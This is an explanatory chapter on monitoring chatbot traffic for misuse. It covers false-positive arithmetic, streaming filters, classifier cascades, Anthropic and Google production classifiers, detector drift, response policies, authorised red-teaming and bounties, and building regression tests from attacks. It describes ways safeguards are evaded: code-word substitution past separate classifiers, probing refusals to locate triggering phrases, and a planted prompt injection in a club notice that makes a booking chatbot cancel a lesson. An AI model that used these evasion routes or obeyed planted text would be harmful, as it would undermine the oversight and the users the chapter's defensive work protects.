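An operator can take weeks to search for coordinated accounts, but someone who asks a chatbot for attack code may get it within seconds. To block the code, the operator has to judge the request while the user waits. It makes that judgement millions of times a day, so a detector that is nearly always right can still be wrong about thousands of people.

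### Ten million conversations a day

Consider a service with 10 million conversations a day, of which 1 in 10,000 is an attack. Its detector has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.3%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Benign** | 29,997 | 9,969,003 | 9,999,000 |
| **Total** | 30,897 | 9,969,103 | 10,000,000 |

Of the 30,897 alerts, 900 are true positives, a precision of about 3%. If a reviewer needs three minutes per alert, reviewing one day's alerts takes about 1,545 hours, or roughly 193 people working eight hours each.

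Catching all 1,000 attacks would raise the detector's precision to only 3.2%. Lowering the false positive rate would help far more. For a flagged conversation to have an even chance of being an attack, the detector can wrongly flag only about 900 benign conversations a day, a rate of 0.009%, or one in 11,000. To show that a detector is this accurate, a tester would need to run it on about 33,000 benign conversations without a false alarm.

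The operator could judge windows of traffic instead. Liu and colleagues measured the same false positive rate, 0.3%, on windows of 1,500 queries. If each conversation is a single query, the service has about 6,667 windows a day, so this detector would raise only about 20 false alerts a day. But it would probably raise almost no correct ones, because the average window would contain 0.15 attack queries, and in their tests the detector missed 41% of windows that contained 75.

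Sorting the traffic by source first can help. Suppose all 1,000 attacks come through one reseller that sends 10,000 queries a day. Windows of this reseller's traffic would contain 10% attacks, and the detector caught windows with that share 93.7% of the time. Each flagged window would still hold about 1,350 innocent queries, so the operator could use the alert to choose which traffic to investigate, but not to decide which users to refuse.

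An operator's choice of which unit to classify matters as much as its choice of classifier. The same 0.3% error rate can produce 30,000 false alerts a day with one unit and 20 with another, and the unit with fewer false alerts may also miss every attack.

### What can run while the user waits

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and most chat services stream the reply, which means that they show each token as it arrives. Checks can run at three points:

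| When | Checks that fit | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| **Before the first word** | A filter on the message, the account's earlier flags, a comparison with its recent messages | Every user waits for them |
| **While the reply streams** | A filter on the reply so far | It has to keep up with the model |
| **After the reply** | Tests on windows or groups of accounts, human review | The user already has the answer |

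A delay of a few tens of milliseconds before the first word will not bother users, so AdvGuard's 33 milliseconds per message would be acceptable. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a safeguard that checks replies as they stream. It delayed the first token by 22 to 25 milliseconds, regardless of prompt length, and made the whole reply take about 12% longer. *Protect* (2025) describes a filter for business applications that saves time by releasing its decision first and logging the explanation afterwards. By the developers' own measurement, the decision on a text takes a median of 65 milliseconds.

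Checks on the reply are harder to schedule because the text doesn't exist yet when the user starts waiting. According to OpenAI's *Streaming output*, a guide to its filtering software, the user by default sees nothing until every check has finished. With streaming switched on, the output checks run while the text is being displayed, and the guide warns that forbidden material may appear briefly before a check flags it.

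A small buffer offers a compromise. Take an invented model that writes a token every 20 milliseconds and a reply of 15 sentences with 20 tokens each. One check takes 40 milliseconds:

| Method | First words appear after | Reply is complete after | Unchecked text shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Check the whole reply, then show it** | 6.04 s | 6.04 s | None |
| **Stream the reply, then check it** | 0.02 s | 6.00 s | All of it |
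| **Pause the model to check each sentence** | 0.44 s | 6.60 s | None |
| **Hold back each sentence while the model writes the next** | 0.44 s | 6.04 s | None |

The last method delays the user by under half a second. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that works this way. The filter detected 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences but wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. The test sets contain many sensitive questions, so the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic should be lower.

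Checking a reply repeatedly gives the filter more chances to make a mistake. WildGuard, an older filter, scored 95.4% on a measure that combines precision and recall when it judged complete replies in one of these test sets. When it judged the same kind of reply sentence by sentence, it wrongly flagged 45% of the safe ones at some point. An operator therefore can't assume that a filter's error rate on finished text will hold during streaming.

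Some filters check every token. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) divides the time for one check by the time the model needs to generate one token. If the ratio is below 1, the decision arrives before the service would show the next token. If a check takes 30 milliseconds and the model generates a token in 20, a service that holds back unchecked text will show one token every 30 milliseconds, so the reply takes 50% longer.

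The software that acts on a flag also has to work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that one participant in a test of Anthropic's classifiers seemed to have found a jailbreak that worked on every question. The cause was a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens, roughly a long paragraph, after the classifier had flagged the reply.

The clustering monitor from Brown and colleagues also suits real-time use, since it hardly delays 99% of traffic. On a service with 10 million requests a day, however, the remaining 1% would be 100,000 requests that wait for a slower check.

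### Cascades

The slowest checks are often the most accurate, and few operators can afford to run them on everything. In a cascade, a cheap check examines all the traffic and passes a small share to a costly one. The average cost per conversation is:

c₁ + e × c₂

The average cost per conversation is c₁ + e × c₂, where c₁ is the cost of the cheap check, c₂ is the cost of the expensive one, and e is the share of conversations that the cheap check escalates. If the expensive check costs 0.2 cents, running it on all 10 million daily conversations costs 20,000 euros a day. With a cheap check that costs 0.01 cents and escalates 5% of conversations, the average is 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.02 cents, or 2,000 euros a day.

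A cascade can also reduce false alarms, because the cheap check only escalates a conversation and doesn't refuse it. Suppose it escalates 980 of the 1,000 attacks along with about 499,000 benign conversations. The costly check then flags 92% of those attacks and 0.2% of the benign conversations:

| | Attacks | Benign conversations |
|---|---|---|
| **All traffic** | 1,000 | 9,999,000 |
| **Escalated by the cheap check** | 980 | 499,020 |
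| **Flagged by the costly check** | 902 | 998 |

Recall is still 90%, but precision has risen from 3% to 47%. The 0.2% rate is hard to achieve because the second check receives the benign conversations that look most like attacks. The second check also can't recover the 20 attacks that the first one missed, so the operator should set the first check to escalate conversations even on weak suspicion.

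Average delay follows the same formula, but it is misleading. If the checks take 10 and 600 milliseconds, the average wait is 40 milliseconds, but users whose conversations are escalated wait 610 milliseconds and the rest wait 10. An attacker who times the replies may be able to tell which messages looked suspicious.

### Production figures from Anthropic

Constitutional Classifiers are language models that Anthropic trained to recognise dangerous requests and replies, mainly those about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Another model generated the training examples from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects, called the constitution. One classifier checks the request. A second scores the reply after each token and stops the reply if the score passes a limit.

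Sharma and colleagues invited people to break the first version, and in more than 3,000 hours of attempts nobody found a jailbreak that got half of the expected detail on all ten target questions. However, that version would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, which is far too much.

A later version, trained to block information about chemical weapons, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. It blocked more than 95% of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the human testers had not attacked this version, so their result and the 0.38-point increase come from different systems. The sample was also small. In 5,000 conversations, 0.38 points is about 19 extra refusals, and given sampling error alone, the true increase could be from about 0.2 to 0.55 points.

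Attackers found ways round the separate checks. Some asked the model to replace the names of chemicals with harmless words, so that the reply looked innocent to a classifier that had not read the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a classifier that reads the request and the reply together. This cost half as much again, so they turned to cascades:

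| System | Computing cost (previous system = 100) | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Previous system, with separate checks** | 100 | 0.073% |
| **One classifier for request and reply** | 150 | 0.038% |
| **Two-stage cascade** | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| **Cascade with an activation-based first stage** | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system saves money by reusing activations, the long lists of numbers that the chatbot's model already computes as it processes text. This activation-based classifier multiplies the numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, in one example, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate language model. To avoid stopping a reply because of one odd word, they trained the classifier on scores averaged over 16 tokens. Only someone who runs the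 model can use this method, because API customers don't receive the activations.

The formula for average compute explains most of the saving. In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of one second-stage check. In the last system, the first stage uses almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the average is 0.055. The roughly eightfold reduction matches the one Cunningham and colleagues report.

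The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored real traffic for a month without acting on it. The paper presents it as a large improvement on the 0.38% from the earlier paper, but its own table gives 0.073% for the previous system, so most of the difference must come from something other than the new design. The system that uses the least compute refuses slightly more than the ordinary cascade.

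On a service with 10 million conversations a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 5,000 refusals. If 1,000 of the conversations are attacks, as in the base-rate example, at least 4,000 of those refusals would be mistakes. Most users will never encounter one, but the mistakes probably affect mainly people who work in chemistry or biology. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals rose more on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

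In about 198,000 attempts to attack the last system, human testers found one serious vulnerability and no jailbreak that worked on all eight target questions.

### Google's activation-based classifiers

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed similar classifiers, which they call probes, to detect requests for help with hacking. When they set the thresholds, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack, because attacks are rare.

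Very long prompts caused the most trouble. A simple classifier that averages its score over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in long prompts, because a few malicious lines barely change the average across hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The researchers selected a version that scores ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest score. It missed 3% of these attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of long benign prompts. Another design that keeps the highest score wrongly flagged 82% of long benign prompts, because a long prompt has many places where a single high score can trigger a false alarm.

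The selected classifier made these errors on other test sets:

| Test set | Error rate |
|---|---|
| **Ordinary coding requests, wrongly flagged** | 0.7% |
| **Benign security questions, wrongly flagged** | 6.7% |
| **Plain attack requests, missed** | 8.6% |
| **Attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories, missed** | 42.5% |

At a false alarm rate of 0.7%, this classifier would raise 70,000 false alarms a day on a service with 10 million benign requests a day, so it works better as the first stage of a cascade. Kramár and colleagues used its score alone when the score was very low or very high, and sent the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of cases sent to Flash, the cascade made fewer errors than either the classifier or Flash alone, though the margins of error are wide.

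They also report that a cascade can outperform Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. If requests are equally long, consulting Flash on 8% of them should cost about a twelfth as much as consulting it on all of them, so that cascade presumably consults Flash less often or on shorter requests.

Google has used what it learned from this work to deploy such classifiers in Gemini. However, the published error rates come from test sets, so they can't be compared directly with Anthropic's refusals on live traffic.

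### One user, many servers

A detector that relies on history needs the whole history in one place, but large services spread requests over many servers, often in several regions. If three servers keep separate records and a detector needs 30 related messages, an attacker whose messages reach the servers in turn can send 87 before any server has 30. A limit of 100 requests a minute becomes 400 if it is applied separately in each of four regions.

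The operator can send each account to the same server every time, but then it has to move the account's history when that server fails or the user travels. It can instead keep one shared record, but reading it from a server on another continent may take a tenth of a second, several times longer than AdvGuard's whole check. A sensible compromise is to keep recent messages nearby for instant decisions and combine the regions' records every few minutes for slower ones, although a fast script can do some damage between updates.

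Storage is less of a problem. An embedding of 1,024 numbers takes about 4 kilobytes, so storing one for each of 10 million daily conversations takes about 41 gigabytes a day. An ordinary hard drive could hold several weeks of these embeddings.

Identifying the user is often harder, because many people may share one address or one API key. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* asks developers to attach a "safety identifier" to each request, so that OpenAI can trace misuse to one person behind a shared key. Vercel's *Safety identifiers* shows how a gateway, a service that relays requests to several model providers, can pass the identifier on.

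Developers have a strong reason to give OpenAI identifiers for their users. If OpenAI's safeguards against hacking detect misuse and the developer has supplied no identifiers, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation. If the developer has supplied them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after warnings and human review.

The system still depends on the developer's honesty. A reseller working with an attacker could invent a new identifier for every request, so that each history would contain only one message. OpenAI's instructions allow the developer to send a session ID for visitors who haven't logged in, and a visitor may be able to change that ID by starting a new session.

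### Text that the operator may not keep or read

Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, require their provider to delete prompts immediately. A hosted model has to read a prompt to answer it, so encryption doesn't hide the prompt from the model. But if only the customer holds the key to the stored copy, the operator can't reread the text later.

For customers who use its zero data retention arrangement, OpenAI adds checks on individual requests to its safeguards against hacking, and a suspicious request may produce an error even in the middle of a streamed reply. This makes sense, because an operator that can't review past requests has to judge each one as it arrives. But single messages provide the least evidence, so the customers with the strictest privacy rules may also get more false alarms.

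An operator can keep some record of past traffic without storing its text. A cumulative-sum test, for example, needs only its running total. But with only that total, the operator can't rescore old messages with a better detector, and a reviewer can't clear an innocent customer by reading what they wrote. Embeddings preserve more information, so a customer who forbids the storage of text may object to them too.

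OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier* tells developers to identify users by a hash of their username or email address, a code that doesn't show the original. This hides the name from a casual reader, but anyone who suspects a particular address can hash it the same way and compare the codes, unless the developer has mixed in a secret value.

Monitoring across accounts intrudes on privacy more than monitoring a single account. When a clustering monitor escalates a request, a model processes it alongside conversations from other customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong. An operator can limit this intrusion by comparing scores and embeddings first and opening the text only after an alarm. The operator will still struggle to explain a suspension if the evidence includes another customer's private messages.

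Privacy also limits research. Sharma and colleagues took their harmless training examples from contractors instead of real conversations, and Kramár and colleagues removed personal details from the traffic they used. Academic researchers usually get no real traffic, so they build substitutes from public data.

### Detectors that go out of date

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) built one such substitute to measure how quickly a detector's performance declines. It contains about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts, dated between February and December 2023. The benign prompts came from real chats. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where people voted for the ones that worked, and the researchers sampled them for each day according to their popularity.

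A small language model trained on the first month of data and then left unchanged missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first, but 5.5% nine months later, because people had started using new ones.

The obvious remedy is to have people label each week's prompts and retrain the detector, which is expensive. Piet and colleagues also tried letting the detector label the new prompts itself and then retraining it on its own labels. These are the results over the whole period, at a false positive rate of 0.1%:

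| Method | Recall |
|---|---|
| **No retraining** | 95.8% |
| **Weekly retraining on human labels** | 99.7% |
| **Weekly retraining on the detector's own labels** | 99.7% |

Retraining the detector on its own labels worked because jailbreaks changed slowly. Each week's new jailbreaks resembled older ones closely enough for the detector to label them correctly and then learn what was new about them. The method still needed enough human labels at the start. When people had labelled only the first week instead of the first month, the self-trained detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. Even at 0.3%, its recall was 97.3%, compared with 99.8% for a detector retrained on human labels.

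An operator should be careful about copying this method, because attacks may be much rarer in its traffic than in the collection, where about 17% of the prompts were jailbreaks. With 10 million conversations a day and an attack rate of 1 in 10,000, a detector with 99.7% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would label about 11,000 conversations as attacks, and only 997 of those labels would be right. Retraining on them could teach the detector to flag innocent users. The operator could set a much stricter threshold for training labels, or have people check the conversations labelled as attacks.

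The test may also have been easier than real traffic. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, each combined with different harmful requests, so the detector often received templates it had already processed. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers weren't trying to evade the detector.

The self-trained detector performed poorly when attacks changed suddenly. Among prompts that drew a harmful reply, it caught only 10% of those made with AutoDAN and 14% of those made with GCG, two automated methods it had not seen in training.

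To find unfamiliar attacks, Piet and colleagues built a second detector that tests what a prompt does:

1. It picks out prompts that drew a harmful reply.
2. A language model separates the disguise from the harmful question.
3. The detector combines the disguise with ten other forbidden questions and sends them to a small language model.
4. If the replies contain at least five kinds of harm, the detector counts the disguise as a jailbreak.

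This method caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts and 79% of the successful GCG ones. Its false positive rate on the main collection was 1%, which would mean 100,000 false alarms a day on the example service, and it works only after the model has replied. It is therefore better for finding new attacks that people can check and add to the training data than for blocking users directly.

### Choosing a response

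The operator can choose a mild or severe response to an alert. The detector in the base-rate example raises about 33 false alerts for each correct one. Before automating a response to every alert, the operator should consider whether stopping one attack justifies imposing that response on 33 innocent people. Stopping one attack easily justifies delaying them by two seconds, but it usually doesn't justify closing their accounts.

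| Response | Harm to a wrongly flagged user | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| **Refuse the request** | Loses one answer | That this message crossed a limit |
| **Slow down** | Waits a little longer | That something looked suspicious, if the delay is noticeable |
| **Demand verification** | Loses time and gives up personal data; some people can't comply | That the account is under suspicion |
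| **Suspend the account** | Loses the service, perhaps for a whole company | That the operator has caught the account, but not necessarily how |
| **Watch silently** | Loses some privacy, but no service | Nothing |

Refusals are the most useful response for an attacker searching for a weakness. Suppose a message has 16 phrases and a filter blocks it because of one of them. The attacker can find that phrase in four attempts by testing half of the remaining phrases each time. A filter that gives a reason reveals more. Microsoft's *Default safety policies* explains that a blocked request on its Azure service returns an error naming the category of harm that triggered the filter. An honest developer needs this to fix an application, but an attacker can use it to decide what to change next. One solution is to give detailed reasons to accounts with few flags and a general refusal to the rest.

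Slowing a user down gives the operator time for a better check. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes this as an early, mild response to a possible violation. OpenAI delays streaming the reply while further checks run, then either starts streaming or stops the request without showing any of the reply. According to OpenAI, some users also see a message saying that the request needs extra safety checks and that they can retry with a faster, less capable model. The message is considerate towards innocent users, but attackers can also learn from it when they have attracted attention.

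Slowing an account down works less well as a punishment, because a script can run unattended overnight and an attacker with 100 accounts can use the others meanwhile. Requiring identity verification hinders such an attacker more, because each account needs a new identity. But it also excludes honest people who lack suitable documents or have good reasons to remain anonymous, so the operator should reserve it for accounts with several independent flags.

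Suspension needs the strongest evidence, and preferably a person should read the conversation first. OpenAI blocks a safety identifier completely after what it considers a high-confidence violation, and says it currently can't unblock an individual identifier. An irreversible response is hard to justify when even a good detector makes mistakes. A developer might be able to restore an innocent customer's access by issuing a new identifier, but a dishonest developer could do the same for an attacker.

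The operator can also make separate decisions about messages and accounts. It might refuse a request after a single high score, since the user loses little, but suspend the account only after a pattern of flags that ordinary use would rarely produce. In the earlier example of a filter with a 2% false positive rate, that pattern was eight independent flags in 50 messages.

Watching an attack without intervening gives the attacker no feedback and may reveal more of the accounts in a campaign. The risk depends on the attack. An operator can watch a script fail at a jailbreak for days, but in an extraction attack, the attacker keeps collecting answers while the operator watches. If a reply could help someone build a weapon, the operator has to refuse the request at once, even though the refusal reveals something about the filter.

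For less urgent attacks, the operator can watch for a while and then suspend all the linked accounts together, so the attacker can't easily tell which message or account revealed the campaign. The delay also gives reviewers time to remove innocent customers from the list of accounts to suspend.

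## Authorised testers, and the exchange of data between testing and monitoring

An operator's list of accounts to suspend may include people who have permission to attack. Suppose three people run the same garak probes against the same model, with identical prompts, timing and client strings. One works for a swimming pool and is testing its chatbot, one is a doctoral student who studies jailbreaks, and one plans to sell any jailbreak that works. They differ in what the target's owner has agreed to and what they will do with the results, but neither difference is visible in a request. A statement in the prompt that the sender is authorised doesn't help the operator tell them apart, because an attacker can write it too.

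This limits what any detector can achieve by reading traffic. Suppose 1 in 1,000 accounts belongs to an attacker and 1 in 4,000 to an authorised tester who sends the same kinds of message. However many flags the operator waits for, the chance that a hostile-looking account belongs to an attacker can't rise above 80%, because there is one tester for every four attackers. The earlier figure of 95% for eight flags in 50 messages didn't account for testers.

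The pool can authorise attacks on its chatbot, but it doesn't own the model behind it, so its permission may not be enough. Anthropic's usage policy conditionally allows security testing when the tester owns the system, has the owner's authorisation, or is taking part in an authorised bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenRouter is a gateway to many companies' models, and its policy, *Red Teaming*, warns that most model and provider terms do not support red-teaming. A customer who tests through OpenRouter without approval risks a ban from the provider, OpenRouter or both.

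Even people who know exactly what a tester asked can disagree about whether it was a jailbreak. In June 2026, the US government restricted exports of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly because of a jailbreak. According to Techzine's *'Fix this code'*, Fable 5 refused when testers asked for a security review of code with known vulnerabilities, but complied when they then asked it to fix the code. Katie Moussouris, who says she was the only outside expert to read the report behind the restrictions, considers this ordinary defensive work.

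### Researchers who lost their accounts

In the best-documented complaint, from March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. An artist who was investigating whether Midjourney's image generator copied existing work lost access repeatedly, without warning or explanation. Repeated suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

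Longpre and colleagues kept most of the cases anonymous and acknowledge that their sample is skewed because it leaves out people who never started such research. They also belong to the group their proposals would protect. Their evidence shows that suspensions happened, but not how often. They also say that fear of losing an account pushes researchers towards milder attacks, which would leave the most dangerous attacks with the fewest independent testers.

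More recent evidence comes from individual cases. In 2025, OpenAI deactivated the account of Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, citing its rules on violence and weapons. Coinlive's *OpenAI Banned Then Unbanned AI Hacker Pliny* reports that he contacted someone at the company and got his account back the same day, with an apology. In April 2026, Anthropic suspended the developer Peter Steinberger over "suspicious signals" and reinstated him within hours, according to Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours*. He thought his attempts to make his agent software work with Claude had triggered the suspension.

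Both men had large audiences, and a less famous researcher may wait longer. *ChatGPT, Gemini và Claude có thể khóa tài khoản*, an article on the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, describes a security researcher called log4j who lost a ChatGPT account for "Cyber Abuse" after writing about taking control of a Samsung television. The researcher denies having used OpenAI's models to find or exploit vulnerabilities. When the article appeared, OpenAI had not confirmed what triggered the flag.

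### Four ways to recognise permission

Since the operator can't infer permission from the attacks, it has to get the information some other way. Each method creates something that a dishonest person would like to have:

| Remedy | What it gives the operator | How people can abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate test endpoint** | An address where all traffic is a test | An intruder can practise attacks without risking a ban |
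| **Registered or signed traffic** | A way to recognise approved tests in production | A thief or dishonest employee can hide a real attack among the tests |
| **Verified access** | The tester's identity and purpose | Applicants can lie, and approved users can resell access |
| **Safe harbour** | Rules that honest testers agree to follow | An attacker can claim good faith, and a company can deny it to a critic |

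A separate endpoint is a copy of the service at its own address, with its own keys. It suits the pool's nightly suite, but results from the copy apply to the live service only while both have the same filters. The copy also needs strict access controls. UK AISI's automated search for jailbreaks relied on accounts exempt from bans, which suggests how useful such an exemption would be to an attacker.

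Registration lets the tester use the live service. OpenRouter asks applicants to describe their research, the models and providers they will test, their techniques and their timeline. Approval usually takes five business days, and OpenRouter then coordinates with the providers so that they don't flag the account. The operator can also compare the traffic with the plan to find requests that the registration doesn't cover, such as questions about nerve agents from a customer who registered two weeks of prompt-injection tests.

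A label such as "red-team test" in each request would be easy to copy. With signed traffic, the tester and operator share a secret key. The tester's program computes a short code from the key, the request and the time, and the operator repeats the calculation to check it. Someone who copies the code can't attach it to a different request, and the operator rejects old timestamps. But a person who steals the key can sign anything, so the signature should protect the account from suspension while leaving the filters on. The thief can then make more attempts without being suspended, but the filters still apply to each one, and a daily limit caps the number of attempts.

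### OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms

Verified-access programmes go further and relax some filters for approved people. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October 2026, has three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| **Defense Access** | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals |
| **Red Team Access** | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development | Organisations, with up to 75 users |
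| **Specialized Access** | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, with up to 25 users |

Individual applicants need a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A red team has to supply evidence such as an accreditation or a redacted test report, and Anthropic reviews applications for the highest tier with the US government. To limit the damage from a stolen or shared account, customers on Defense Access must replace their API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 they can't use long-lived keys at all. On Anthropic's API console, they also assign the access to a workspace separate from ordinary customer traffic. Anthropic normally requires data retention too, so that it can monitor for misuse. Anthropic had good reason to tighten its checks, since it named security research programmes among the routes that people most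 often exploited to open fraudulent accounts.

When OpenAI began its equivalent programme, *Trusted Access for Cyber* warned developers and security professionals that the company's monitors might disrupt legitimate work while it calibrated its classifiers. Under the programme's terms, OpenAI approves specific organisations, API keys and user IDs for defensive and authorised security work. Customers may not share or sell the access without written consent, and must report any suspected misuse immediately. They must also cover third parties' claims arising from misuse of the approved credentials, without the usual limits on liability. This liability gives a large company a strong reason to guard its keys, but it could deter a small research group from applying.

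Both companies reserve the right to withdraw access at their own discretion. The programmes let people use a model to test other systems, whereas the doctoral student wants to attack the model itself. Anthropic states that its programme adjusts only the cyber safeguards, so approval would not let a tester past the filters on biology.

For attacks on the models, the main official route is a bounty:

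- OpenAI (2026) runs a private programme for universal jailbreaks of its biological safeguards. Applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the top reward is $50,000.
- Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* invited experienced red-teamers to apply to look for universal jailbreaks on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers planted text that hijacks a user's agent, provided the attack works at least 50% of the time. It also covers ways to get round anti-automation controls and account bans, so an outsider can earn money by defeating the kinds of detector described in earlier sections. Ordinary jailbreaks are out of scope.

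None of these schemes covers a student who wants to publish a study of how often a chatbot produces insults. The 50% rule also excludes attacks that work one time in ten, although a script can easily make ten attempts.

### Safe-harbour promises

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow set rules. Longpre and colleagues argue that AI companies should offer good-faith researchers a legal safe harbour, which would protect them from lawsuits, and a technical one, which would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because an automated ban can end a project even if no one sues.

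They argue that this would not help attackers, because the protection depends on what a person did, not on what they claimed beforehand. Someone who breaks the disclosure rules or harms users loses it. That reasoning works well for lawsuits, which come after the fact, but less well for accounts, because an operator that waits to see whether a tester behaves responsibly may already have given an attacker dangerous answers. For account access, they suggest that universities or non-profits could vet researchers and issue them traceable API keys. The institution would be responsible for any misuse, so it would have a reason to check applicants carefully. The alternative is a transparent appeals process, which costs an operator less but leaves an innocent researcher locked out during the appeal.

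Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, covers technical flaws in the company's websites and systems and excludes red-teaming and adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks by email, but its safe harbour applies only to research within the policy, and the company alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. OpenAI extended its own safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the 2024 proposal, although Longpre and colleagues still found the safe harbour's scope ambiguous.

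HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. *Safe Harbor* (HackerOne, 2026) states that the protection covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures, and that a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith or withdraw protection retroactively. These terms are an improvement, but each company has to opt in, and opting in does not expand the list of systems that researchers may test. A company's promise also cannot protect researchers from criminal prosecution.

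### From a production attack to a regression case

Testers and operators can also help each other by exchanging data. An attack that succeeds in production can be used as a test, although it needs some work before a pipeline can run it.

Suppose a customer of the swimming pool asks the chatbot when Saturday's gala starts, and the chatbot answers but also cancels someone else's lesson. A reviewer finds that a swimming club's notice contained a planted instruction in Welsh. The booking log confirms that nobody asked for the cancellation, so the developers start building a regression case on their test copy.

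The developers first remove personal data from the transcript, replacing the customer's phone number, the stranger's name and a booking reference with invented ones in the same format. A person also reads the transcript, because a search for names and numbers would miss a remark about someone's knee operation. The developers then rerun the attack to check that the replacements haven't broken it, and it works eight times out of ten.

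Next, the developers look for the shortest form that still works. They cut part of the text, make ten attempts, and keep the cut if at least five succeed. With this rule, they have less than a 1% chance of rejecting a cut that leaves the success rate at 80%, and an even smaller chance of keeping one that lowers it to 10%. They remove the customer's small talk, then most of the notice. When they remove a sentence that claims to come from the pool's manager, only one attempt succeeds, so they put it back. They end up with one question and a 40-word notice.

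The short form shows which words matter and takes less compute to run. But length can be part of an attack, for example when extra text buries an instruction where a filter is likely to miss it, so the developers also keep the full cleaned version for the release suite.

Then they label the expected behaviour. "The attack fails" is too vague, because a chatbot that crashes would pass. Braintrust recommends fixed rules for unambiguous events such as an unauthorised tool call, so the judge here can check the booking system directly. The finished record looks like this:

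| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| **Input** | A question about the gala, and the 40-word notice |
| **Expected behaviour** | The chatbot gives the start time and leaves every booking unchanged |
| **Benign partner** | A customer asks to cancel their own lesson, and the chatbot cancels it |
| **Rerun after** | Any change to the prompt, model, notice board or tool permissions |
| **Review date** | One year from now, or when the notice board closes |

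Without the benign partner, the developers could pass the test by making the chatbot refuse all cancellations.

They also write ten variants, which change the language, the wording, the place where the instruction appears or the action it demands. The developer who fixes the fault sees six of them, and a colleague withholds the other four. The first fix is a filter that looks for phrases from the notice:

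| Test | Successes before the fix | After the phrase filter | After requiring the customer's confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original, 10 attempts** | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Six visible variants, 60 attempts** | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| **Four withheld variants, 40 attempts** | 25 | 22 | 0 |

The phrase filter would have seemed to solve the problem if it had been tested only on the visible cases. The second fix works better because it limits what the chatbot can do, however the notice is worded. But once a developer has used the withheld variants to choose a fix, those variants are no longer a fresh test, and the colleague has to write new ones.

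On the review date, the owner renews, rewrites or retires the case, which keeps the suite from filling up with cases that no longer test anything. Deleting cases automatically would be risky, since a year without failures may only mean that the fix is still in place.

### Training a detector on red-team logs

Data can also pass from testing to monitoring. Red-team logs are attractive for training or testing a detector because, unlike production traffic, they are already labelled.

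The main danger is that the detector learns to recognise the tool. If every attack in the training data came from one program, that program's client string separates attacks from customer messages perfectly. After the developers remove the string, the detector can still use the program's usual opening phrase or the fact that every test ran at 2 a.m. The pool's detector might learn that any message containing "marigold" is an attack, although no real attacker knows the word. If the developers took their benign examples from a public collection of film reviews, the detector might also learn that messages mentioning films are benign.

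The usual check doesn't reveal this error. Developers often train on a random 80% of the examples and test on the other 20%, but a tool that rewords each attack 50 times will put near copies in both parts. The remedy is to leave out a whole tool, train on the rest, and test on the one left out. An invented detector trained on logs from four tools might give these results:

| Tool tested | Recall, random split | Recall, whole tool left out |
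|---|---|---|
| **Tool A** | 99% | 71% |
| **Tool B** | 98% | 62% |
| **Tool C** | 99% | 35% |
| **Tool D** | 97% | 58% |

The right-hand column better predicts how the detector will do against an unfamiliar attacker, and the 35% deserves more attention than the average. Tools often copy the same published jailbreaks, so developers should also leave out whole attack families, such as all role-play attacks, wherever they came from.

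Real detectors can have similar gaps. Piet and colleagues' self-trained detector missed most of the successful attacks from two automated methods that were not in its training data, although AdvGuard performed well on unfamiliar extraction attacks.

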